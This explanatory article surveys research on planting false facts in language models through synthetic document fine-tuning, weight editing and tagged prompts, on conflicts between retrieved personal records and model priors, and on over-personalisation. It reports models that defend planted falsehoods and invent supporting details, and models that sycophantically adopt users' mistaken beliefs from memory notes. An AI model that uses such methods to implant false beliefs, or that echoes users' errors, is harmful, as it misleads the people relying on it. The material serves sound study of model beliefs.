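*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) measures "belief depth", the degree to which a planted fact behaves like one the model learned in pretraining. It tests whether the model uses the fact in related tasks, keeps it when challenged, and represents it internally as it represents known truths. One planted fact was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, though the usual temperature is 350°F.

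The researchers tested whether the model used the baking temperature in tasks that depend on it only indirectly. The model had to write code for a smart oven, advise on heat safety in a commercial bakery, or estimate bakeries' equipment maintenance costs, which depend on how quickly hot ovens wear out. Another model judged whether each answer fitted 450°F or 350°F better.

The researchers challenged the model in several ways. They told it that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. They showed it a passage recommending 450°F and asked what was wrong with the passage. They also had a second model argue against the claim for four turns.

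The internal test used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The probe was trained on true and false statements about unrelated things, such as companies and plants, then applied to statements about cakes. The planted fact passed if the probe classified statements giving 450°F as true and those giving 350°F as false.

After training on documents about an inverse-cube law of gravity, a model used the law to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, a forum post that replicates some earlier results, argues that models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than clear-cut beliefs, and that measuring these tendencies is the core problem.

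### Three ways to plant a fact

Slocum and colleagues planted 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights. They sorted the facts by how strongly each contradicts what the model had already learned. The cutoff in the table is the date the model's training text ends.

| Grade | Facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law |
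| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Event after the cutoff | 5 | The Syrian government crushed the uprising of December 2024 |

The cake temperature counts as egregious. For each fact, the researchers wrote several paragraphs describing a world where it is true, with supporting background and consequences, and then tried three methods of planting it.

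Claude wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions for prompting, and the researchers used whichever worked best. To edit the weights directly, they used AlphaEdit, which changes the weights in one part of the network so that a phrase such as "the optimal temperature for cake baking" leads to a new answer.

The third method was synthetic document fine-tuning. A program generates many documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, that all presuppose the claim. The model then learns to predict their text, as in pretraining. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents per fact, averaging about 500 tokens each. Generating these 20 million tokens cost about $80. They trained only an adapter.

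Training on these documents alone made the model bring up the planted fact in unrelated conversations. The researchers reduced this by mixing in 40,000 ordinary web pages and starting each synthetic document with a tag excluded from the loss calculation. The model could then learn the content while associating the habit of mentioning it with the tag.

### What survived argument

Prompting and document training both affected related tasks. A model that had learned the false law of gravity even changed its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Weight editing mostly failed, often teaching the model one consequence of a fact without the rest.

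The variety of the documents mattered. A model trained on 40,000 paraphrases of a single description did about as well on direct questions as one trained on the varied documents, but much worse on related tasks.

Models given a false claim in the prompt usually abandoned it when challenged. One such claim was that Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion rights in 2022, when they had rejected it. The prompted model gave the true result when told that it had learned something false. The model trained on documents repeated the false result, including an invented margin of 52% to 48%, and defended it throughout the debate.

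Extra reasoning didn't help much either. Slocum and colleagues planted six of the facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length, and let it write up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. Its position changed during the reasoning in at most 10% of cases. One answer included the common advice of 350°F but still gave 450°F.

Egregious facts, those that contradict basic knowledge, remained fragile. The model learned most facts from 2,000 to 10,000 documents (1 to 5 million tokens), but more documents kept helping with the egregious ones. Repeating 2,000 documents for as many training steps as the full 40,000 worked well for plausible facts, but it lowered acceptance of one egregious fact, about a programming convention, from 80% to 50%. On most tests, the probability the model assigned to the false answer before training explained about 60% of the variation between facts.

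Evidence from the models' internal activations is less clear. The ordinary probe classified most planted facts as true after either prompting or document training, although the prompted model abandoned many of them when challenged. Slocum and colleagues then planted 20 false and 20 true statements in a smaller model and trained stricter probes to separate true statements from false, including planted ones. These probes flagged most of the planted falsehoods, but missed all five events dated after the training cutoff and three of the five dated before it. The probes may have detected the style of the synthetic documents rather than disbelief, because those documents used words expressing surprise far more often than web pages do.

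### When the training text is only a statement

Training on documents works partly because the documents spell out what follows from a claim. A model can learn much less from training on the bare claim than from reading it in the input. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) tested this with invented subjects.

In one test, the text introduced fictional celebrities by name and then described them, as in "Daphne Barrington" followed by the title of a film she had directed. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash then had to pick the right name from four, given only the description. It was almost always right with all the text in its input, but almost always wrong after fine-tuning on the same text, scoring well below the 25% expected from guessing. The fine-tuned model kept choosing names that had come at the end of other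 training sentences, whatever the question.

The gap between fine-tuning and prompting was smaller when the facts formed a connected body of knowledge, such as a hierarchy of animals and their properties with made-up names. Fine-tuned models then answered reversed questions better than chance, though putting the facts in the prompt still worked better. Adding model-written rephrasings and inferences to the fine-tuning data closed the gap, and in many cases fine-tuning then worked better than the prompt. The varied documents in the cake experiment probably help in the same way.

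Fine-tuning a model on "Mara eats fish but not meat" might not help it answer "Which of my guests can't have the lamb?", but including the same sentence in the prompt probably would.

### A prompt that the model treats as knowledge

Synthetic document fine-tuning needs a new training run for each set of facts. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model that would accept any statement in a tagged part of its prompt. Each training example had a false fact inside the tag, followed by a document written as if the fact were true. The model learned to predict the document but not the tag.

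They then tested it on facts that were not in the training data. The "belief rate" counted only answers that relied on the fact without naming the prompt or the tag as the source anywhere, including in the model's written reasoning. Before training, a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights had a belief rate of 0.09 on simple questions. Its answers sometimes relied on a tagged statement but nearly always named the source. The belief rate rose to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000.

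In one example, the tag contained the claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. When asked how old Apple was, the trained model wrote that it remembered the founding date and calculated an age of 28.

The same program generated the training and test facts, which probably made the test easier. After training on 4,000 facts, the model scored about 0.76 on facts from that program and about 0.6 on false claims from two public datasets. A larger Qwen model with 27 billion weights acted on about 90% of tagged facts, but in at most 20% of cases it did so without citing the prompt.

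Resistance to argument improved less. After a user told the model twice that it was wrong, the original model still asserted the false fact in 0.6% of conversations and the trained model in 47%. Models trained on thousands of documents about a single fact continued to assert it more often.

Sutradhar and Roger then added reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for acting on the fact without mentioning its source. This raised the share that survived two rebuttals to 55%. But the reward was almost the same measure as the belief rate, and they warn that training on that measure makes it harder to trust. The model may just have learned to stop mentioning the tag.

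Sutradhar and Roger also used a Jacobian lens, which translates a model's internal states into words, to count words such as "false" and "incorrect". These words were common when the original model read a false fact and almost absent in the trained models. This suggests that the trained models didn't internally represent the facts as false. However, before the reinforcement learning, the count didn't predict which facts the model would keep under pressure. They regard the method as a research tool and don't propose it for models in public use.

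### Asserting what the model still disbelieves

A model can learn to state a fact in its answers while its internal states still favour the opposite. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) found in *Knowingly Wrong* that this mismatch can affect the model's behaviour elsewhere. They trained a model in two ways on false outcomes for 12 recent events whose real outcomes it had already learned. One dataset came from instructions to assert the false outcome and never admit it was false. The other described a coherent world in which that outcome had happened.

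Both datasets, one that drilled the false outcome and one that explained it with a coherent story, made the model state that outcome. Some of the models also began giving harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. They did so more often the more strongly a probe showed that they still favoured the truth (for the drilling dataset, the correlation was 0.96 on one set of questions). The coherent story produced fewer such answers for 11 of the 12 facts. Filters for harmful text flagged almost nothing in either dataset. With 12 facts and one main model, the correlation doesn't prove that the leftover disbelief causes the harmful answers, but it is a reason to write training documents that explain a change instead of just drilling the new answer.

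### From facts about the world to records about a person

None of these experiments used a real person's record, so applying them to Mara is inference. The most obvious difference is that a model has no existing knowledge of her diet to overwrite, which should make the fact easier to train into the weights. In the experiments of Slocum and colleagues, planted facts about events after the cutoff were the hardest to tell from genuine knowledge, though these false facts were also plausible to begin with. The side effects of training against a model's existing knowledge should also be smaller for Mara, but they might matter more for a famous vegetarian who has started eating meat.

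When the statement was in the prompt, the model's lack of prior knowledge had the opposite effect. Sutradhar and Roger found that events after the cutoff were a weak point on every test, because the model knew nothing about them and attributed them to the text it had been given. A model that reads Mara's note would probably likewise write "Your notes say you don't eat meat."

That answer would count as a failure in their experiment, but Mara may well prefer it. If the note is wrong, she learns that there is a note to correct. If a program guessed her diet from one restaurant order, a model that claims to just know her diet would hide how weak the evidence is. She might not want a citation with every recipe, but she would want the model to give its source when she asks.

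Resistance to argument isn't always good for Mara. When she writes that she now eats chicken, the model should accept it immediately, because she is the authority on her own diet. It should be harder to persuade when it reads on a restaurant's web page that everyone loves the lamb. A test for personal records would need to score both cases, which a single measure of how often the model resists changing its answer can't do.

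Teaching a model her diet through documents would also take far more text than she could supply. All her published writing comes to about 1.3 million tokens, near the low end of the amounts from which models learned the false facts, and hardly any of it is about food. A fact that contradicts nothing might need less text, but a program would still have to invent most of the documents, including dinners that never happened, and the model could learn those too. One model trained on documents containing a false fact about financial markets cited their invented researcher and hedge fund in its answers.

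Warning labels may not prevent this. Slocum and colleagues began each document with a notice that it was synthetic and false, but the notice reduced acceptance only of egregious facts. Training on documents can also make models worse in general at telling real things from invented ones. Sutradhar and Roger asked models trained on single facts whether made-up rivers, companies and people were real. These models gave "real" an average probability of 0.34, compared with 0.01 for the original model.

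A diet is also the easy case, because it is a fact with clear consequences. Slocum and colleagues tested only isolated facts and left values for later work. Mara's wish for blunt criticism is partly a fact about her and partly a request about how the model should behave. The model may have no data about Mara, but it has already learned from millions of other people to expect that someone who finishes a novel usually likes to be congratulated.

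## Conflicts between retrieved records and what the model expects

A model's parametric prior is what it expects from its weights alone, without a record in its input. Suppose Mara finishes her novel, and software adds the note "Dislikes congratulations" to the input of a model that expects novelists to enjoy them. The model's reply depends on how it combines the note with its prior.

### Three kinds of conflict

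A knowledge conflict is a contradiction between two sources a model draws on. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) distinguishes two kinds, one between the input and the model's weights and the other between two passages in the input. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) describe a third kind, in which the weights hold inconsistent information.

| Conflict | Example |
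|---|---|
| Input against weights | A note says Mara dislikes congratulations, but the model expects her to like them |
| Input against input | One retrieved note says Mara eats fish, and another says she has stopped |
| Weights against themselves | The training data included a profile that calls Mara a vegetarian and an interview about her favourite mackerel recipe |

Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, created the third kind. They wrote biographies of 2,000 invented people and gave 1,000 of them a second biography that changed one fact, such as the person's university. They then continued training four small models on all the biographies. When asked for the changed fact, each model gave the second version for about half of the 1,000 people with two biographies.

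The researchers also trained a copy of each model without the contradictory biographies, and compared how certain the two models' predictions were at each layer. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, certainty rose steadily in both models up to about layer 40. After that, it fell in the model trained with the contradictory biographies but kept rising in the other. The other three models showed the same pattern in their last layers.

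### A stored answer and a default

A model's prior about a famous fact is an answer stored in its weights. For example, the weights link Poland to Warsaw, so a passage that names another capital contradicts them. The weights usually hold nothing specific about a private person, so the model's prior about her is a default drawn from people who resemble her.

A default and a record can both be true. Most novelists may enjoy congratulations even though Mara doesn't, so the model can accept her note and keep the generalisation, as long as it doesn't apply it to her. But a wrongly applied default is harder to notice than a wrong capital city, because a reply congratulating Mara looks polite to other people.

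A model may follow its input simply because it has no stored answer that conflicts with it. Fouilhé and colleagues gave models false statements about who wrote certain books, and the smaller models almost never answered with the real author. Most of these models couldn't name the authors without the false statements either, so the result may not show that they favored the input over stored knowledge. *MemoReason* (2026) tests the effect of familiarity more directly by replacing well-known names with invented ones while keeping the document's structure, the question and the reasoning the same. If a famous novelist were replaced with an invented one, the model's stored facts about that novelist would no longer apply, but its general expectations about novelists still would.

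### How far a record should move a default

Bayes' rule gives a standard for how much a record should change an expectation. Suppose 95% of people like Mara welcome congratulations, so the odds are 19 to 1 in favour of the default. A program then infers from one of her chats that she dislikes them. Suppose such a note is 10 times as likely to appear if she really dislikes them as it is if she doesn't. This number is the likelihood ratio, and the new odds are the old odds divided by it:

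19 / 10 = 1.9

Odds of 1.9 to 1 correspond to a probability of 1.9/2.9, or about 66%, so the default is still more likely to be correct. A second, independent note of the same quality divides the odds by 10 again.

| Evidence that Mara dislikes congratulations | Odds for the default | Probability of the default |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 to 1 | 95% |
| One record with a likelihood ratio of 10 | 1.9 to 1 | 66% |
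| Two independent records with a ratio of 10 | 0.19 to 1 | 16% |
| One record with a ratio of 1,000 | 0.019 to 1 | 2% |

The last row is closer to the right weight for Mara's own words. Hardly anyone who enjoys congratulations writes "Please don't congratulate me on anything", so that sentence alone should outweigh the default. A ratio of 10 is reasonable for a program's guess.

The second record counts in full only if it is independent of the first. If a program saves two notes from the same remark, the second note has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability of the default stays at 66%.

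The rarer a preference is, the more evidence a system needs to infer it. If only one person in 1,000 shared Mara's dislike, a record with a likelihood ratio of 10 would still leave a 99% probability that the default was right. A system that weighs weak evidence correctly will therefore serve people with unusual preferences worst, unless they state their wishes outright.

A model also shouldn't always act on the more likely possibility. If a model reads a note and estimates a 34% chance that a guest is allergic to peanuts, it should leave peanuts off the menu even though the guest could probably eat them.

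### From swapped names to coherent passages

In early experiments, models often gave answers that contradicted the text they were given. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took questions that a model answered correctly from a passage and replaced the answer in the passage with another name. In a passage about the United States declaring war in April 1917, they replaced Germany with Taiwan. When asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany.

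They measured this with the memorisation ratio:

*M* = *p*_o / (*p*_o + *p*_s)

Here *p*_o is how often the model gives the original answer and *p*_s is how often it gives the substitute. Models trained to answer Google search questions gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and those trained on questions about news articles did so up to 75% of the time. The ratio rose as model size increased from 60 million to 11 billion weights. Models also often gave an answer that was neither the original nor the substitute.

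When Longpre and colleagues added passages with swapped answers to the training data, the models almost stopped reverting to memorised answers. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found that models also relied mostly on retrieved passages when the search used in training usually found the right ones.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that swapping names made the passages unconvincing. For example, a passage that calls London the capital of the USA and places the Washington Monument there still points strongly to Washington. They had each of eight models answer a question and write a background passage supporting its answer. ChatGPT then wrote a coherent passage supporting a different answer. If a model named Demis Hassabis as chief scientist of Google DeepMind, the new passage might describe Jeff Dean in that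 job. The researchers discarded cases in which a model changed its answer after reading its own background passage, because its original answer was not firm.

When the coherent passage was the only evidence, the models readily adopted its answer. When the input also contained a passage that agreed with their original answer, they tended to keep that answer. Under Bayes' rule, a passage that only repeats information the model already has should have little effect. If a search returns Mara's note along with a general article on encouraging writers, the article's agreement with the model's default could lead the model to disregard her note.

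### When the wording decides

Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 models with prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". They used 47,299 prompts about capitals and smaller sets about athletes, books, companies and languages. Larger models tended to give the memorised answer more often. In 17 of the 31 models, memorised answers were also more common for countries that people mention more often, though this effect disappeared in Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested. Replacing the bare false statement with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens made every model follow the input more often, by 1 to 57 percentage points.

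Other changes had large effects even though they added no evidence.

| Change to the prompt | Model | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| State the false capital twice instead of once | Every Pythia model | 85–97% of answers follow the input |
| Insert 128 tokens about plant cells before the question | Pythia, 2.8 billion weights | Answers that follow the input rise from 29% to 93% |
| Insert the same text | Qwen3, 4 billion weights | Answers that follow the input fall by 28 points |
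| Replace the question with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" | Qwen3, 14 billion weights | Memorised answers rise from 0% to 95% |

The first row is the clearest departure from Bayes' rule, since copying a sentence adds no new evidence. This also matters for memory stores, because if a program saves the same guess about Mara three times, the model may treat the guess as much better supported than it is. The last row may partly reflect what models learn from ordinary text, where "of course" usually introduces something well known. The models received these prompts as raw text without a chat format, so an assistant might behave differently in conversation.

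The wording of a note also affects how likely a model is to accept it. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, phrased each of 3,462 false claims in 19 ways and analysed the answers of 16 models. They counted a model as persuaded only if it accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. Commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" and appeals to authority persuaded models more than average. Reports of someone's belief ("My brother believes...") and hedged claims ("might be") persuaded them less.

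Some of this is sensible, because a hedge signals weaker evidence. A memory system could use this by writing "Mara asked not to be congratulated" for a direct request and "Mara may dislike congratulations" for a guess. But models also gave extra weight to claims written as if for a small child, even though that tone is no evidence that a claim is true.

### Why changing a single attention head is unreliable

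An attention head is a part of the network that moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. In 2023, Qinan Yu and colleagues reported that some heads promote the answer in the input and others the memorised one. If these roles were fixed, a developer could make a model follow personal records by strengthening the first group or weakening the second.

*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) found that the same component can contribute both kinds of information at once. Fouilhé and colleagues, summarising that work, write that heads can also switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly, and that the effects of changing several heads aren't additive. A setting that makes a model follow a note about Mara's diet might therefore make it ignore one about her drafts.

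*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* proposes a method called JuICE, which runs the model twice. The first run records the output of the attention heads that contribute most to the desired answer, and the second adds a scaled copy of that output back in. Pham and colleagues tried it on conflicts between facts stored in the model's weights, using 30 heads per answer. It switched the model to the other answer in 84–99% of cases with invented biographies, but only 48–78% of cases with real-world facts.

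Pham and colleagues also looked for heads that handle conflicts in general. They selected heads that contributed strongly in at least half of the cases and replaced the output of those heads with output from the model trained without contradictions. This switched at most 52% of answers about invented people and 29% of answers about real-world facts. They conclude that separate circuits probably retrieve the competing facts, and that the stronger signal determines the answer. With any of these methods, somebody has to choose which answer to strengthen, so the methods can't determine whether Mara's note or the default is right.

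### Stated identity against stereotype

Most of these experiments use facts such as capitals. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, studied something closer to what a model assumes about a person by default. They generated 14,000 conversations in which a simulated user introduces themselves and then asks for six recommendations or pieces of advice about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. In some conversations, the user states an age, gender, race or economic status but then mentions only things stereotypically associated with another group, such as a man talking about designing clothes.

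The researchers tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They trained probes on each model's internal state to identify the user's group from the introduction, then reapplied them as the conversation went on. They also asked the models direct questions, such as "What is my race?", and made indirect requests that depend on the user's background, such as asking for a story about a festival from "my culture".

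When the user stated no identity, stereotyped content strongly affected how the models internally represented the user. For Google's Gemma, the probe classified users as Asian in 98.8% of conversations with stereotypically Asian content, compared with 7.4% of neutral ones. When asked for a festival story after such a conversation, Llama wrote one featuring Korean street food and K-pop.

Stating an identity helped but did not always override the stereotype. In several groups of conversations with Gemma, the probe predicted the stereotyped group 56–74% of the time and the stated group only 24–39% of the time. For Llama, the probe predicted the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations.

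The effect on answers was smaller. When asked directly, the models generally did not name the stereotyped group. When asked indirectly, only Gemma showed a consistent effect, and only for gender, where mentions of the stereotyped group rose by 8 to 26 percentage points. The probes therefore give clearer evidence of a distorted picture of the user than of distorted behaviour. The findings are also limited because the simulated users spoke in templates and many of the stereotypes were American.

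Even so, the experiment shows how weak cues could outweigh a clear statement. If each of six hobbies were three times as common among women, treating them as independent evidence would multiply the odds that someone with all six is a woman by 3⁶, or 729. But hobbies tend to go together, so the real ratio would be much lower, and a man's statement that he is a man should easily outweigh it. Similarly, Mara's conversations might contain dozens of signs that she is a typical novelist and only one sentence about congratulations.

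Neplenbroek and colleagues could correct the model's internal representation of the user by pushing it towards the group the user had stated. The stated group then ranked as most likely in more than 77% of conversations. If they pushed too hard, the answer was little more than the group's name. The method worked less well for users who had not stated a group. Pushing the model towards "no information" made its indirect answers mention the stereotyped group even more often.

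### A stated preference against a cultural norm

In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) tested how six models handle conflicts between a person's preference and what people around them expect. In one scenario, a guest at a dinner in India would rather start eating while the food is hot than wait for the host. The models had to choose between following the norm and allowing the preference. The researchers built 318,720 versions, varying the countries, ages and genders of the two people and which of them favoured the norm.

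In an analysis by type of preference, the models allowed the preference in about a quarter of cases on average. Rates varied widely between models, from under 1% for Mistral to over 70% for Llama in one set of tests, and some of the paper's other averages are closer to 15%.

A quarter is not obviously too low. Borah and colleagues also asked 200 people in five countries what they would do themselves, and the share who chose the preference ranged from 23% in the United States to 42% in Brazil. A guest may reasonably prefer good manners to hot food, so neither choice counts as correct.

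More worryingly, the strength of the preference made almost no difference. Models allowed 24.4% of low-stakes preferences, such as using whichever hand is free, and 23.5% of strong ones, such as those about health or privacy. If the models were weighing the person's reasons, the second figure should be clearly higher. The evidence is rough, though, because GPT-4o invented the preferences and the researchers sorted them by keyword.

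The people in the study agreed least about scenarios set in their own country. A national norm is therefore a poor guide to what any one person wants, even when most people can name the norm. A direct test of this problem would pair people whose views are unusual for their group with typical members, give the model equally good records of both, and compare how often it does what each person wants.

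### Context-aware decoding

A developer can also make a record count for more while the model is generating text. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed context-aware decoding, which compares the model's predictions with and without the added text and exaggerates the difference. For each possible next token *y*, the new probability is proportional to

*p*(*y* | *c*, *x*) · [*p*(*y* | *c*, *x*) / *p*(*y* | *x*)]^α

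where *x* is the request and the reply so far, *c* is the retrieved record and α sets the strength of the effect. With α = 0, the model behaves as usual.

Suppose Mara's reply can begin with only two tokens, and the model weighs her note exactly as in the Bayesian example.

| First token | Without the note | With the note | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Congratulations" | 95% | 66% | 38% | 16% |
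| "Which" | 5% | 34% | 62% | 84% |

With α = 1, the formula counts the note's likelihood ratio twice, so the result is the same as for two independent records. This helps if the model gives notes too little weight. Shi and colleagues report that the method improved factual accuracy by 14.3% when a Llama model summarised documents, and that it was particularly effective when the input contradicted what the model had learned.

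But the method doubles the weight of a wrong guess just as it doubles the weight of a true statement. It can also magnify the effect of irrelevant notes. If a note about Mara's train raised the probability of an odd word from 2% to 4%, decoding with α = 1 would raise it to about 8%. The model also has to make two predictions for every token. Only someone who controls how the model generates text can use the method, so Mara can't turn it on in an ordinary chat product.

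### Mediating between one person and the population

A system can instead give the model a description of what people in general want and ask it to weigh that against Mara's record. *From Personal to Collective* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls these two sources global memory, which comes from everyone's history, and local memory, which comes from one user's. For models whose weights a developer can't change, a version of the paper's system, LoGo, writes both memories into the prompt and tells the model to "balance their contributions".

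A second version trains the mediator. It first trains a shared adapter on all users' histories in time order, so that recent trends count for more. It then freezes that adapter and trains a small personal one on each user's history to learn how far that user departs from the shared pattern.

The prompt version brought modest gains with Claude 3.7. With a profile and a retrieved example, accuracy at tagging films rose from 58.1% to 60.1%, but with only a profile, the average error in predicting users' ratings grew from 0.241 to 0.286. In the trained version, global memory helped the quarter of users with the shortest histories, raising accuracy on one classification task from 62.0% to 66.7%.

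Global memory is most useful when the system has little information about someone, but it is also a written version of the default Mara wants the model to drop. Wang and colleagues grouped users by how active they were, not by how unusual their tastes were, so the averages could hide losses for people with unusual tastes, like Mara. The method also needs other users' histories, which a memory store on Mara's computer would not have.

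### Asking the person

A model that can't tell which source to follow could ask the user. Lower confidence might be a signal to ask, since Longpre and colleagues found that models were less confident with the altered passage than with the original for 64–74% of questions, depending on the test set. A system could instead decline to answer when confidence is low, but the researchers point out that this only replaces wrong answers with missing ones. Asking may not settle a fact about the First World War, because the user may not know the answer either, but it would help with Mara, who knows whether she wants to be congratulated.

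Asking only when confidence is low would still miss many conflicts, since in the remaining 26–36% of cases the models were no less confident. A model that has fully adopted the default would congratulate Mara with no drop in confidence. It would be safer for the system to ask whenever a note conflicts with what the model would have written without it.

Questions also take up Mara's time and try her patience. If a wrong reply would bother her ten times as much as a question, the model should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 10%. After one weak note, its best guess has a 34% chance of being wrong, so it should ask. After she has written "Please don't congratulate me on anything", the chance is about 2%, and asking would suggest the model had ignored her. When the system does ask, it should save her answer in her own words, including any limits she sets, so that it can rely on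 what she said instead of guessing.

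## Records applied where they do not belong

Mara's neighbour Tom has died, and she asks an assistant to write to his widow. The software retrieves the note "Wants blunt criticism of drafts" because a letter is a piece of writing, and the model writes, "Tom smoked for forty years, so this can't have come as a shock." The note is accurate and current, but it is about feedback on Mara's own drafts. The model let it override a sound default for writing to the bereaved, which is the opposite of ignoring her record and falling back on the default.

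### Notes that have nothing to do with the request

*OP-Bench* (2026), a test of over-personalisation, counts it as an error when an answer includes details about the user that the request doesn't call for. Earlier research on personalised systems found that such details make text more tiring to read and can feel intrusive.

In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) gave four models a request and one user preference, and asked whether the answer should ignore the preference, take it into account or be governed by it. When the preference was irrelevant, people recognised this 86% of the time and the models 6–38% of the time. When it should have governed the answer, GPT-4.1 was right 96% of the time. With several preferences at once, people judged all of them correctly in 73% of cases, and no model did so in more than 6%.

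One cause is that a model is more likely to use words that appear in its input. When a user asked for a gift for a cat, an irrelevant preference made words such as "reunion" and "lively" more likely, and the answer drifted towards a party. Similarly, a note containing "blunt" and "criticism" could make harsh words more likely in Mara's letter. Feng, Gan and colleagues suspect that more capable models are worse at ignoring notes because they attend more closely to their input. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.1, but the smallest model did worst, so the evidence for a trend is weak.

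Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, tested 18 models on requests where they might wrongly apply memories from one part of a user's life to another, such as using memories about school to answer a health question. The median failure rate was 53%, and rates ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a Qwen reasoning model. These rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers searched for combinations of memories and requests that made models fail, and counted a failure if any of three answers failed. When they swapped in random memories from other test cases, failure rates fell by a factor of 2 to 12. Models therefore seem most likely to misuse notes that are superficially related to the request, such as a note about drafts when the user asks for a letter.

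### Letters to other people

For *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) invented 10 users, each with about 150 stored details. Five of these were writing preferences, such as a humorous tone, emojis or the nickname "Rambo". Ten models wrote on the users' behalf to formal recipients, such as tax officials and loan officers, in 39 situations. Human annotators had decided which preferences suited each letter. For example, bold type was acceptable in a letter to a tax official, but jokes were not.

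The table shows how often four of the models applied unsuitable and suitable preferences. The last two columns give the rates after the researchers told the models to use only preferences that suited the task.

| Model | Unsuitable | Suitable | Unsuitable, with instruction | Suitable, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 89% | 13% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61% | 88% | 41% | 85% |
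| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 53% | 88% | 14% | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 87% | 22% | 87% |

One loan application opened with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!"

Yoon and colleagues conclude that models that follow preferences better also apply them more often where they don't belong. Mistral 7B, the weakest model, fits this pattern, with only 50% of suitable preferences applied and 38% of unsuitable ones. Turning on step-by-step reasoning also raised both rates in the two model families they compared. But the pattern is less consistent among stronger models. Six of the ten models applied 86–89% of suitable preferences, but anywhere from 41% to 86% of unsuitable ones.

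The annotators judged by social norms and left out cases on which cultures might disagree. If Mara knows that the widow can't stand sentimental letters, a plain one would be kinder, but Mara would have to tell the assistant this.

### Judging relevance and writing the answer

Models can often recognise an unsuitable preference and still use it. Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, took the preferences and recipients from BenchPreS and first asked models only to label each preference "apply" or "suppress". Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion weights, labelled 99% of the unsuitable ones "suppress". When it wrote the letters, another model rated the leakage of those same preferences at an average of 9.4 out of 10.

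The models also rejected 74–81% of the irrelevant preferences in Feng and Gan's data, compared with 6–38% in the original test. Jang and colleagues used newer models, an English translation and two labels instead of three, so a model's apparent ability to judge relevance depends partly on how researchers test it.

They then asked for the labels and the letter together, with the labels first. A Ministral model with 8 billion weights rejected 19% of unsuitable preferences, down from 84%. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, the answer followed a wrong label more often than it contradicted a correct one. So the main problem was deciding which preferences were suitable, and those decisions changed once the model also had to write.

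To measure the change, the researchers used a score:

*s* = log *p*(apply) − log *p*(suppress)

Telling the model that it would have to write a personalised answer next raised this score before it had written any of the answer. Telling it to write "Task completed." next did not. For a Ministral model with 14 billion weights, the score rose by an average of 2.44 on the letters, which multiplies the odds of "apply" by about 11. If the model had given a 20% chance that bluntness belonged in the condolence letter, a rise of that size would bring it to 74%. The models still ranked suitable preferences above unsuitable ones about as well as before, so they could still tell them apart but were too ready to apply both kinds.

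### Beliefs that a model treats as evidence

Suppose Mara says that antibiotics shorten a cold, and the assistant explains that they don't work against viruses. A memory program may save only "Believes antibiotics shorten colds". When she later asks what to take for a cold, the model receives her belief without the correction. If it recommends antibiotics, this is sycophancy, or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy. Preference fine-tuning can also increase sycophancy.

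For *Recalling Too Well* (2026), Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues generated chats in which a simulated user expressed a mistaken view about science, medicine or morals. They later asked a model a question on the same subject, giving it either the full chat or notes that a memory system had extracted from it. They counted how often a model that answered correctly without any history gave the user's mistaken answer when it had the chat or notes.

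| What GPT-5.2 received | Moral questions | Science and medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Full chat | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 41.2% | 3.5% |
| Notes from MemOS | 34.3% | 2.6% |
| Notes from Zep | 18.1% | 3.7% |

The moral questions came from stories that most people agree on, but a model might still reasonably give some weight to a user's moral views. The science questions are a cleaner test of factual distortion, and the effect on them was small.

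The notes did more harm than the full chat largely because they left out the assistant's replies. When the assistant in the chat disputed the user's moral view instead of supporting it, the switching rate with Zep fell from 24.8% to 15.7%, but with Mem0 it barely changed, from 43.7% to 42.1%. When the user accepted the correction, Mem0's rate was 6.9%.

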